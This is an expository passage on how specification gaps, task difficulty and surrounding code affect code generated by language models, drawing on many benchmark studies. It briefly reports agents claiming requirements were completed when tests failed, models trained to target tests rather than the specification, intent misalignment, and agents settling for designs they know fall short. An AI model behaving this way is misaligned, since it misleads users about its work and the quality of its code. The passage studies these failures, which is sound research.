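That warning sign is the basis of a method for repairing specifications. It has four steps, which the `longest` docstring with the missing tie rule can illustrate:

1. **Find competing readings.** Generate several solutions from the same specification and run them on the same inputs. On `['b', 'a']`, one solution returns `'b'` and another returns `'a'`.
2. **Ask about the difference.** A good question here is "If two strings are equally long, which one should the function return?"
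3. **Update the specification.** Add the answer as a rule, preferably with the input that exposed the problem as an example.
4. **Write the code** from the updated specification.

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes an early system that automates this procedure. The system generates several programs and, if they behave inconsistently, prompts a language model to write targeted questions. After the user answers, it refines the requirement and generates the final code. The researchers had ten people use the system with GPT-4, then simulated users' answers to run larger experiments. Most later studies also use a simulated user, typically a language model that can see the full specification.

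Comparing solutions can miss a gap in the requirements. If a model always fills the gap in the same way, as usually happened in the DevIntent experiment, all its solutions will agree. So it is worth adding edge cases by hand and checking that each result is what the user wants.

Asking a model directly whether a description is ambiguous works poorly, at least with older models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval+ descriptions that contained an ambiguous word, but only 51% of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. The test paired each ambiguous description with its clear original, so flagging every description would have given almost the same result.

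The third step matters because answers in a conversation help models slightly less than a complete specification does. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models all the right questions and answers as a dialogue before the models wrote any code. This helped considerably, but the models still did slightly worse than when the original description included the same information.

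### How often models ask

By default, models have tended to ask too few clarifying questions. *Benchmarking the Communication Competence of Code Generation for LLMs and LLM Agent* (2024) introduced HumanEvalComm, which tests whether models ask clarifying questions about defective HumanEval problems. HumanEvalComm does not label the specific gap in each problem, so it is hard to tell from its results which kinds of gap models notice. *ClarifyCoder* (2025) uses synthetic examples to train a model to ask instead of guessing.

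Fang and colleagues took 419 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and deleted one, two or three pieces of necessary information from each, without adding or rewriting anything. For every deletion, they wrote a key question whose answer was the deleted text. In each of up to six rounds, a model could either ask one question or submit code. If its question matched a key question, it received the answer. Otherwise, it was told that nothing was ambiguous on that point.

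The incomplete problem descriptions had an average of 1.65 gaps each. GPT-5 asked an average of 0.70 questions per problem before writing code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 with extended reasoning. GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the problems when given the incomplete descriptions and 52.5% when given the full ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning solved 34.3% with the incomplete descriptions and 50.0% with the full ones.

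To measure question quality, the researchers gave more credit for asking a key question early. A new key question in round *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 in the first round and 0.63 in the second. They divided the total by the highest possible score for that number of rounds. On a problem with two gaps, a model that asks an irrelevant question, then a key question, and then stops scores 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest average, 0.30, while GPT-5 averaged 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.12.

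Models asked about some gaps much more often than others. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning always asked about missing rules for numerical precision, but none of the five asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, a category that includes tie-breaking. The damaged `longest` has this kind of gap, which these models usually filled by guessing.

Some of the failures in this benchmark had little to do with asking questions. One problem begins with a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty, and the model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. Another problem asks for the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions) that begins with a given string. After the researchers deleted the sample showing that `ABC` gives `ABCBA`, the model's program appended the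 reversed string, which gives `ABCCBA`. The deleted lines were useful reminders, but both programs also contradicted the text that remained.

Coding agents can also fill gaps in a specification by asking for more information, and doing so helped in a study by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025). *Ambig-SWE* gave agents shortened versions of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The agents almost never asked for more information unless their instructions told them to. When asking was compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

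In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) left that decision to newer agents. The benchmark has 150 software tasks and 150 tasks in SQL, a language for querying databases. Each task contains three to five "blockers", which are missing details (42%), ambiguous requests (36%) or contradictions (22%). Many become apparent only as the agent explores the code or database. The agent can use a tool to question a simulated person, who gives useful answers only to questions about a blocker.

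The researchers gave each agent three attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once:

| Model | Software, full information | Software, must ask | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

The drop is so steep partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking, and because an agent has to resolve every blocker to succeed. If an agent has a 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others, it resolves all four in only 13% of attempts. The figures therefore don't show how often ordinary requests fail, but they do show that these agents did not reliably find every gap.

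Asking about everything is no solution either, since the user has to answer. Trinh and colleagues combined two measures: precision, the share of questions that concern a real blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the questions resolve. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on SQL and 29.9% on software. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to improve this score. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between the two domains.

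In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it could read the SQL task and ask questions but could not look at the database. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the task description often contained both conflicting statements. An agent therefore needs to explore its environment to know what to ask.

### Asking a client before writing software

In ordinary commissioned work, the client knows more than the written request contains but may not be available throughout the project. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modelled this situation with 100 tasks based on real software jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. GPT-6 Astra extracted the important requirements from the original requests and the recorded conversations between clients and freelancers, and two reviewers with industry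 experience checked the resulting tasks. Each task has between three and seven requirements, for a total of 512.

The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of project files it can inspect. It then questions a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the full requirements but answers only what the agent asks. A second agent checks each answer for accuracy before the coding agent receives it. There is no fixed limit on the number of questions.

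When the coding agent decides it knows enough, the researchers freeze the conversation and start two separate runs from it. In one, the agent writes the software without further contact with the client. This run succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test, and the result determines the implementation score. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the software should do. A judge gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a wrong one, and these grades determine the clarification score. Keeping the runs separate prevents the questions from reminding the agent of requirements while it is coding.

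| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead is uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. Its 95% confidence interval is 58% to 76%, and Claude Opus 5's is 53% to 72%. Astra also helped write the requirements, tests and reference solutions, which might have given it an advantage.

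Li and colleagues ran two of the weaker models under three conditions to find out how much of the difficulty came from missing information. The agent either had no contact with the client, could ask questions as usual, or received the complete requirements at the start.

| Model | No contact | Questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

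Comparing Luna's three scores helps separate the causes of its failures. Asking questions raised its success rate by 43 points. Supplying the complete requirements raised it by another 26 points, a gap due to information that Luna had failed to get from the client or to understand. Luna still failed 25% of tasks with complete requirements. Those failures reflect the difficulty of the programming, provided that the requirements really were complete and the tests fair. To check the tests, Li and colleagues built a second correct implementation of every task, and all of these passed.

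Small mistakes account for much of that remaining 25%. With complete requirements, Luna met 93.2% of individual requirements, but a task fails if even one is unmet. If the mistakes were spread at random over tasks with five requirements each, only about 70% of tasks would have none.

Better questioning would probably help. When the models stopped asking, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model. The models could work out some of the rest from the project files. They still gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

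### When the agent can explain the requirement but codes it wrongly

For each model, between 6.1% and 7.8% of the 512 requirements had a correct explanation but failing code. In a task on historical data, for example, Luna correctly explained that malformed data should raise an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its code began by converting the input to a list. An empty dictionary (a Python table of keys and values) was malformed input for this task, but converting it produces an empty list, so the function treated it as a valid empty history and raised no error.

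Cases in which a model explains a requirement correctly but writes code that fails its tests make up a larger share of failures in the strongest model, Astra. Astra's code failed the tests for about 11% of requirements, and Astra explained more than two-thirds of those correctly. For Luna, the figures were 18% and one-third. This suggests that as models get better at finding out what a client wants, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from the coding. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model explains the requirements and writes the code in separate runs, and a direct question may elicit a detail that was missed in the coding run.

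A model can also write correct code after giving an incomplete explanation. In another task, Luna's explanation of a search filter left out what should happen when nothing matches, but its code correctly returned an empty result. A model's summary of the requirements is therefore useful for catching misunderstandings before coding starts, but it can't replace tests of the finished function.

Li and colleagues also compared asking before coding with asking during it. When the agents could keep questioning the client as they wrote the software, Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26% and that of GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 39% to 13%. Their clarification scores also fell. The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up new answers with earlier assumptions already built into the code. This result is compatible with the HiL-Bench finding that exploration reveals gaps, because the SWE-Clar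 agents could also inspect the project files before and between their questions. Both results fit a process in which the agent explores first, then asks questions, and writes the code last. If a new gap appears during coding, the agent should update the specification and check the existing code against it.

### Requirements scattered among colleagues

In a larger organization, there may be no one who knows all the requirements. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places agents in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each with different responsibilities and limited knowledge. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real software projects. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent starts with a note of about 200 words, and the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent also has to reconcile conflicting information from colleagues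 and workplace records.

The two best models, which Cornelißen identifies as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments, respectively. When Xuan gave Astra the complete requirements at the start, it passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but did not complete a larger share of the assignments. Complete requirements had greatly increased the share of finished tasks in SWE-Clar, but they did not do so here because coding errors remained in nearly every assignment.

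The agents generally knew whom to ask. Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions about a topic to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements colleagues held. Xuan found that agents did not follow up when a colleague put off answering, and sometimes left out requirements they had obtained. Tests failed for 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed. A written list of requirements, with a source for each and a test to run before marking it done, would guard against all three problems.

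## Judging how hard the task is for a model

A task can be too hard for a model even when the specification is clear and complete. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks despite having every requirement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses a larger sample of 4,404 specifications based on changes to real software. Two models made a combined 16 attempts at each specification, and every attempt failed on about a fifth of them. For 575 of these, or 13% of the benchmark, the researchers found no gap in the specification that could explain the failure.

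### Chained steps and mixed-up variables

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested how difficulty affects Codex by writing 13 small string operations, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character, and chaining several of them in one docstring. Every added step cut the share of correct solutions by a factor of two to three, even though each operation is easy to describe and code. They argue that human programmers are different, because someone who can code a chain of two steps should be able to code a chain of any length.

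Codex also attached operations to the wrong variables, or to none, especially when the docstring mentioned many of both. In the paper's example, a function called `do_work` takes four numbers, `x`, `y`, `z` and `w`. The docstring says to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of all four numbers. Codex wrote a four-line body.

Suppose `x` is 5, `y` is 1, `z` is 2 and `w` is 6. The function should return 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

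1. `t = y + 3` is correct and gives 4.
2. `u = x - 4` is correct and gives 1.
3. The next line should subtract 4 from `w`, but Codex skipped that step.
4. `v = z * w` should multiply all four numbers. It multiplies two, one of which is the unreduced `w`, and gives 12.
5. `return v` returns 12. The function never uses `t` or `u`.

The docstring is unambiguous, and Codex could certainly write `w - 4`, having just written `x - 4`.

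### How small error rates compound

If a specification has *n* requirements, and a code model meets each one independently with probability *q*, it meets all of them with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*. This simple formula produces the kind of fall seen in the chaining experiment.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
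| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Codex's results correspond to a *q* between a third and a half. Luna scored far higher in SWE-Clar, at 93.2% on individual requirements taken from paid software jobs. The table also shows why a modest improvement in a model can look like a large one. Raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a function with 20 requirements from rarely right to usually right.

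The formula also gives a reason to split up a hard function. With *q* = 0.9 and ten pieces, a model that writes everything at once needs 2.9 attempts on average, or about 29 pieces of code. If the user can test each piece and regenerate only the faulty ones, the average falls to 11 pieces. With *q* = 0.5, it falls from 10,240 pieces to 20. The reduction depends on tests that catch every faulty piece, and on the pieces fitting together afterwards.

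The formula relies on the strong assumption that a model meets each requirement independently of the others. Suppose a model always meets every requirement on half of its tasks, and meets each requirement with probability 0.8 on the other half. It meets 90% of requirements on average, but with ten requirements per task it completes 55% of the tasks, well above the 35% in the table. The formula underestimates the completion rate when failures cluster in a few hard tasks, and overestimates it when one requirement makes another harder to meet.

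### Many requirements at once

To measure the effect of adding requirements, a study has to keep the underlying task the same. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, did this with ten models from 2024 and early 2025. They added between one and ten instructions to writing tasks, and between one and six style rules to MBPP's Python problems, such as a maximum line length or a required licence notice. On both kinds of task, the share of responses that met every instruction fell as the list grew. But the share of Python functions that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as they added style rules.

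We can check the formula against one set of their results for the writing tasks. With five instructions, 57.4% of responses met them all, which implies a *q* of about 0.895. The formula then gives 0.574², or 33%, for ten instructions, but the actual figure was 21.3%, which implies a *q* of about 0.857. Each instruction seems to have been harder to meet in longer lists, although those lists may also have contained a different mix.

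This can happen even when the instructions are unrelated. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and a list of independent word-replacement rules. The chance of a correct replacement still depended on the number of rules. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy dropped below 95%.

Newer models can follow more instructions at once, but they also have limits. Kutomanov reviews a study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models for a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 given words. At 500, even the best models included only 68% of them. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost every answer broke at least one. Models can follow most rules and still get this result, since a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in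 only 1.7% of its answers. For a function, though, one broken rule can make the result useless.

The kind of constraint matters as well as the number. Kutomanov also describes experiments by Mittal in which a rule about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt is easy to try and often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. By contrast, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that varying the output format, the role assigned to the model or the urgency of the request changed GPT-4.1 mini's average pass@1 by no more than 1.6 points.

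Long specifications also tend to go with lower scores. *VerilogMonkey* (2025) sorted problems in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, by the length of the reference code. Success rates fell as the code got longer, and across the three benchmarks they also fell as the specifications got longer. This is consistent with the finding that added detail helps, because a long specification usually describes a complicated circuit, and cutting the text wouldn't make the circuit simpler.

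### Composed functions in current models

The closest modern counterpart to the Codex chains is *CodeWalk* (2026), a system that joins small, verified programming problems into larger ones. Developers can make the chains as long as they like, so the benchmark can stay difficult even after models can solve the individual problems. Frontier models did substantially worse as the chains grew. Failures on the separate parts explained only some of the drop. The rest came from combining the parts, which is the kind of interference that makes *q<sup>n</sup>* an overestimate. Training on these tasks can reduce the problem, and it raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by up to 34.1 percentage points.

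Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval, whose docstrings often involve several steps, and they should have little trouble with a chain of simple operations such as converting text to lowercase and deleting characters. Their performance still declines as the chain gets longer when each step is a programming problem of its own.

The type of task affects where the decline begins. In *Playing Psychic* (2026), researchers joined problems from several benchmarks into chains and tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, on them. On short Python functions, the models mostly worked through the chain one function at a time, and their performance dropped little. They did much worse when they had to fill in a missing block of code that depended on distant parts of the program. In the failures the researchers read, the models often lost track of what one function passed to the next.

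Nested function calls don't have to cause errors if a model handles each call reliably. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tests CWM, a model that predicts what code will do when it runs. With five functions nested inside one another, CWM predicted the result correctly every time, as long as the data contained no strings. It was less reliable on string functions, even in a single call, and its accuracy fell below 90% on ten of the 25 tested. It averaged 95.3% on the other 15, which would compound to about 79% over five calls. A model needs some of this ability to check its own code, although writing code is a different skill.

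### What else makes a function hard

The number of requirements in a task does not show how they affect one another. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) introduces CodeSpecWeave-Bench, a set of tasks in which a decision about one requirement constrains the others. Scores range from 44.0% to 74.0%, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. `do_work` is a very small example of such a task, since its final product depends on every earlier subtraction and addition.

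Tracking many changing values is itself difficult for models. In work by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov reviews, models had to read a stream of updates to named values and then give the latest value of each name. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, was almost perfect with two names but scored below 5% with 46, although the text stayed the same length. A coding agent can avoid some of this difficulty by running the program and printing the values.

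Other functions are short but require an insight. Programming competition problems isolate this difficulty fairly well because they state the rules in full and need no special libraries. On APPS, an early collection of such problems, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory tier, 0.14% of the interview tier and 0.02% of the competition tier with one attempt per problem. By 2025, GPT-5, given the full descriptions, was solving about half of the LiveCodeBench problems that Fang and colleagues used. If the required insight is an algorithm, the user can sometimes supply it, as the jump in scores on the parallel programming tasks showed.

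Tasks that call a library are difficult because they require knowledge of that library's interface. In *DevBench* (2026), which tests such calls as a separate category in six programming languages, the leading models scored between 33% and 38%, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B scored 18.1%. A competent programmer would look up the interface in the documentation, and pasting the relevant page into the prompt, or letting an agent find it, gives the model the same information.

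The effect of dependence on other code is harder to isolate. The leading models did best in DevBench's low-context category, where they scored between 46% and 54%, compared with 40% to 44% over the whole benchmark. This would be expected if surrounding code adds difficulty, but the categories also differ in other ways. BOBA is closer to everyday work because a solution has to fit into an existing project, but when a specification was never solved, it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the project and how much from the requested change.

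Finally, a request can be so abstract that the model has to work out the requirements itself. "Make a fair schedule" is a shorter specification than the one for `longest`, but someone has to decide what counts as fair before anyone can write the code. Chen and colleagues observed in 2021 that Codex struggled with high-level specifications. Models are still weakest on tasks that depend on judgment and have no checkable target. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports an extreme result from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation is a research task, unlike writing a function, but the result suggests that a person should decide what "fair" means before asking for the schedule.

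### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps because the reasoning becomes part of the text that determines the next token. A model working on `do_work` can first list the four final values, `x - 4`, `y + 3`, `z` and `w - 4`, and then copy them into the code. It can also compare its draft with the docstring and correct the mistake before answering.

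The study of required words by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, as Kutomanov describes it, suggests that reasoning changes how accuracy falls as the list of words grows. GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first, lost accuracy exponentially. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost flawless up to a certain number of words, then declined quickly and became erratic. Their success on a moderately long specification is therefore a poor guide to how they will do on a slightly longer one.

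More reasoning can also end in failure. The models in *Playing Psychic* sometimes got stuck on nested dependencies, going over the same possibilities until they reached the token limit without an answer. Splitting the function or running part of the code would give a stuck model something new to work with, while raising the limit would only allow more repetition.

On CodeSpecWeave-Bench, longer outputs were associated with lower scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.0% of the tasks with an average of 17,200 tokens, while the GPT model with the longest outputs solved 66.0% with an average of 31,800. A weaker model may write more because it makes more mistakes and has to fix them, so this comparison between different models doesn't show that extra effort lowers the score. Testing that would require running the same model on the same tasks at several effort settings, with repeated attempts at each.

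An agent sometimes finds the right solution while reasoning and then abandons it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term specification satisficing for cases where an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement but settles for another as good enough. In one example, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to extend cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects. It first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed, as the task required. It then favoured preserving a certain error, which the task didn't mention, and committed to a different design before writing any code. The agent's reasoning shows that it had already found the right approach, but someone looking only at the failed tests might conclude that the task was too hard.

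### Task length in human working time

A single number for difficulty would be convenient, and the best-known candidate is the time a skilled person needs. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, averages their successful times, and fits a curve to the model's results. With difficulty linear in the logarithm of time, the curve has the form

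P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. At *t* = *h* the result is one half. How long the model itself takes does not enter into it.

Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November, adding some tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Most single functions take a person much less than 16 hours to write, so length alone should rarely prevent a leading model from writing one.

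The length of a task isn't enough to predict whether a model will write a particular function correctly. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Human completion time is an especially poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, a range that includes many ordinary functions. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Knowing that a function would take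 a programmer 20 minutes instead of five therefore barely helps predict whether a model will get it right.

The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon were ten hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

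Success rates inside companies are lower than these horizons suggest. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeed on 79% of training-run checks but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

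Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, task-length horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index of model ability, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, METR's own description of its tasks gives reason to expect a gap in this direction. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and the people who set the human times start with no knowledge of the project. An employee's two-hour task may depend on months of earlier conversations and familiarity with the code, which the agent can access only if somebody has written them down.

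## How surrounding code and comments change the result

A prompt usually contains more than the specification. An editor may send the rest of the file along with the docstring, and a coding agent reads other files, comments and project notes before it writes anything. All of this text affects how the model scores each possible next token, so if a nearby function handles ties differently from what the docstring requires, the model may not follow the docstring.

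### What each kind of training predicts

A model trained only to continue text learns which code tends to follow which. Sloppy code often follows sloppy code, so such a model should write worse functions in a bad file even if it can write better ones. It should also repeat common mistakes from its training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models generated buggy versions of code much more often than the fixed versions, although their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes. The method of collecting bugs may have favoured ones that look like normal code, which would exaggerate the effect.

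Further training on instructions rewards a model for following the prompt. This should help when the request is right but the surrounding code is wrong, and hurt when the instruction is wrong or out of date. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared models before and after this training and found that, as a side effect, the trained models tended to add unnecessary code around the answer. In one case, the extra branches made the program fail.

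Training that rewards passing tests favours correct behaviour only where the tests check for it. It doesn't directly favour either of two versions that both pass, so the model's habits or the surrounding code may determine which one it writes. It can also teach a model to target the tests rather than the specification. Most current models have had all of this training, so any of these failures can occur in the same model.

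### The Codex experiment with buggy prompts

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested how buggy surrounding code affects Codex. They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, then gave Codex 158 HumanEval problems to solve under three conditions. Each problem came after three examples with correct solutions, three examples with buggy solutions, or no examples. They chose the examples at random from the 30 problems, excluding the one Codex was solving. Some prompts also included a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

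One of the buggy examples is the function `bf`, which takes the names of two planets and should return the planets between them. The solution looks up both planets in a list ordered by distance from the Sun and returns those listed after the first and before the second. This works for Jupiter and Neptune. When the second planet is closer to the Sun, as with Earth and Mercury, the function runs without an error but returns no planets, although the docstring gives Venus as the answer.

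Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code helped a little, but most of the gap remained. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so part of the gap comes from correct examples improving its code.

### Intent misalignment or inability?

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was intent misaligned. By their definition, a model is intent misaligned if it produces output B in some case where the user would prefer output A, and two conditions hold:

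1. The model is capable of producing A.
2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model that fails the first condition is just incompetent, and one that fails the second has no way to determine what the user wants. The definition doesn't address whether a model has intentions of its own, and it uses "capable" broadly. A model counts as capable of something if it can be brought out by a better prompt or by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or if the model succeeds at another task that requires the same ability.

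For the first condition, the researchers cited the better code that Codex wrote after correct examples. For the second, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. They did not do that fine-tuning, so this half of the argument is plausible but untested.

Chen and colleagues also considered the objection that the buggy examples may have been so unlike the training data that Codex could not have written good code after them. In that case, the first condition would fail, and the result would show a lack of robustness to unusual input. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos.

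That reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Even if each bug is ordinary, three subtly wrong documented functions in a row may be rare. A useful control would put three strange but correct functions in the prompt. If those harmed the output as much as the buggy ones, strangeness would be a better explanation than the bugs.

### Unfinished bugs and swapped names

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put a bug inside the function the model had to finish. They reversed one operator in a HumanEval solution, cut the solution off after that point and asked a model to continue. In one example, the function should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The altered line subtracts each transaction from the balance instead of adding it, so two deposits appear to put the account in debt.

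CodeGen-2B, an open model from 2022, scored 54.9% when it continued a correct beginning, 9.3% with no beginning, and 3.1% when it continued a buggy one. Most often, the model carried on as if the bug were not there. This test is harsher than the Codex experiment because the models could only add text after the bug, and sometimes no continuation can make the function correct. A low score therefore doesn't establish that the model could have done better. In the Codex experiment, the buggy functions were complete and separate from the one being written, so they never ruled out a correct answer.

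The opposite failure occurs when a model ignores surrounding code that it should take into account. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,000 functions from GitHub. Each prompt began with a line such as `len, print = print, len`, which swaps the names of two built-in Python functions so that `print` measures length and `len` displays text. The study compared the probabilities that models gave to two bodies for each function, one that respected the swap and one that ignored it. Every model whose probabilities could be measured favoured the body that ignored it. When early chat models were asked to pick the correct version, even the best were right less than 20% of the time.

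Copying nearby bugs and ignoring a swap look like opposite mistakes, but a model that writes the most familiar continuation would make both.

Models can also reproduce known bugs when the prompt contains none. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave models real Java code up to a line that had once contained a bug. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. Of the buggy lines that GPT-4o wrote, 82.61% matched the historical bug exactly. On a collection of more recent bugs, only 117 of GPT-4o's 567 buggy lines (21%) did, which suggests that it had memorized many of the older bugs. Guo and colleagues graded the lines by their similarity to the buggy and corrected text, so a correct line written differently could count as a failure.

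### Comments that contradict the code

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change the function the model writes. The ReCode benchmark (2022) and NLPerturbator (2024) test models on this kind of variation. Vaguer wording, as in the study by Akli and colleagues, can remove information from the prompt, and a false comment adds incorrect information.

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added false comments to working programs and asked 17 models to predict the programs' output, which depended only on the code. Comments that misdescribed individual lines lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, and plausible but wrong hints about the output lowered it by 11.1.

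Telling the models to ignore comments barely helped when they had to answer immediately. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% with clean code, 39.7% with misleading comments, and 41.8% when the prompt also told it to ignore them. The instruction helped more when the model worked step by step, raising its score with misleading comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% it reached on clean code.

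Models trained to reason before answering were mostly much harder to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 lost at most 2.3 points to wrong hints. OpenAI's o3-mini was an exception. At its high reasoning setting, it fell from 100% to 71.6% on the harder set of problems. These experiments measure how well models read code. A model that misreads a helper function is likely to misuse it, but the effect on writing code may be larger or smaller.

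### Following a diagnosis the model can tell is wrong

Newer models have had much more training on instructions, and they fail differently. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, asked five models to repair 538 faulty Python programs. Each prompt contained a correct diagnosis of the bug, a confident diagnosis that placed it in the wrong part of the code, or no diagnosis. All five models did worst with the wrong diagnosis, though it affected GPT-5.3 Codex least. For the open models, the wrong diagnosis was clearly more harmful than none.

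The researchers then showed the same models the wrong diagnoses and asked whether each one identified the real cause. The models usually answered no. This is more direct evidence for the second condition of intent misalignment than the 2021 experiment offered, because it showed that the models could tell a bad diagnosis from a good one. The first condition holds for any program that a model could repair without help. But recognizing a mistake when asked about it directly may be easier than noticing it during a repair.

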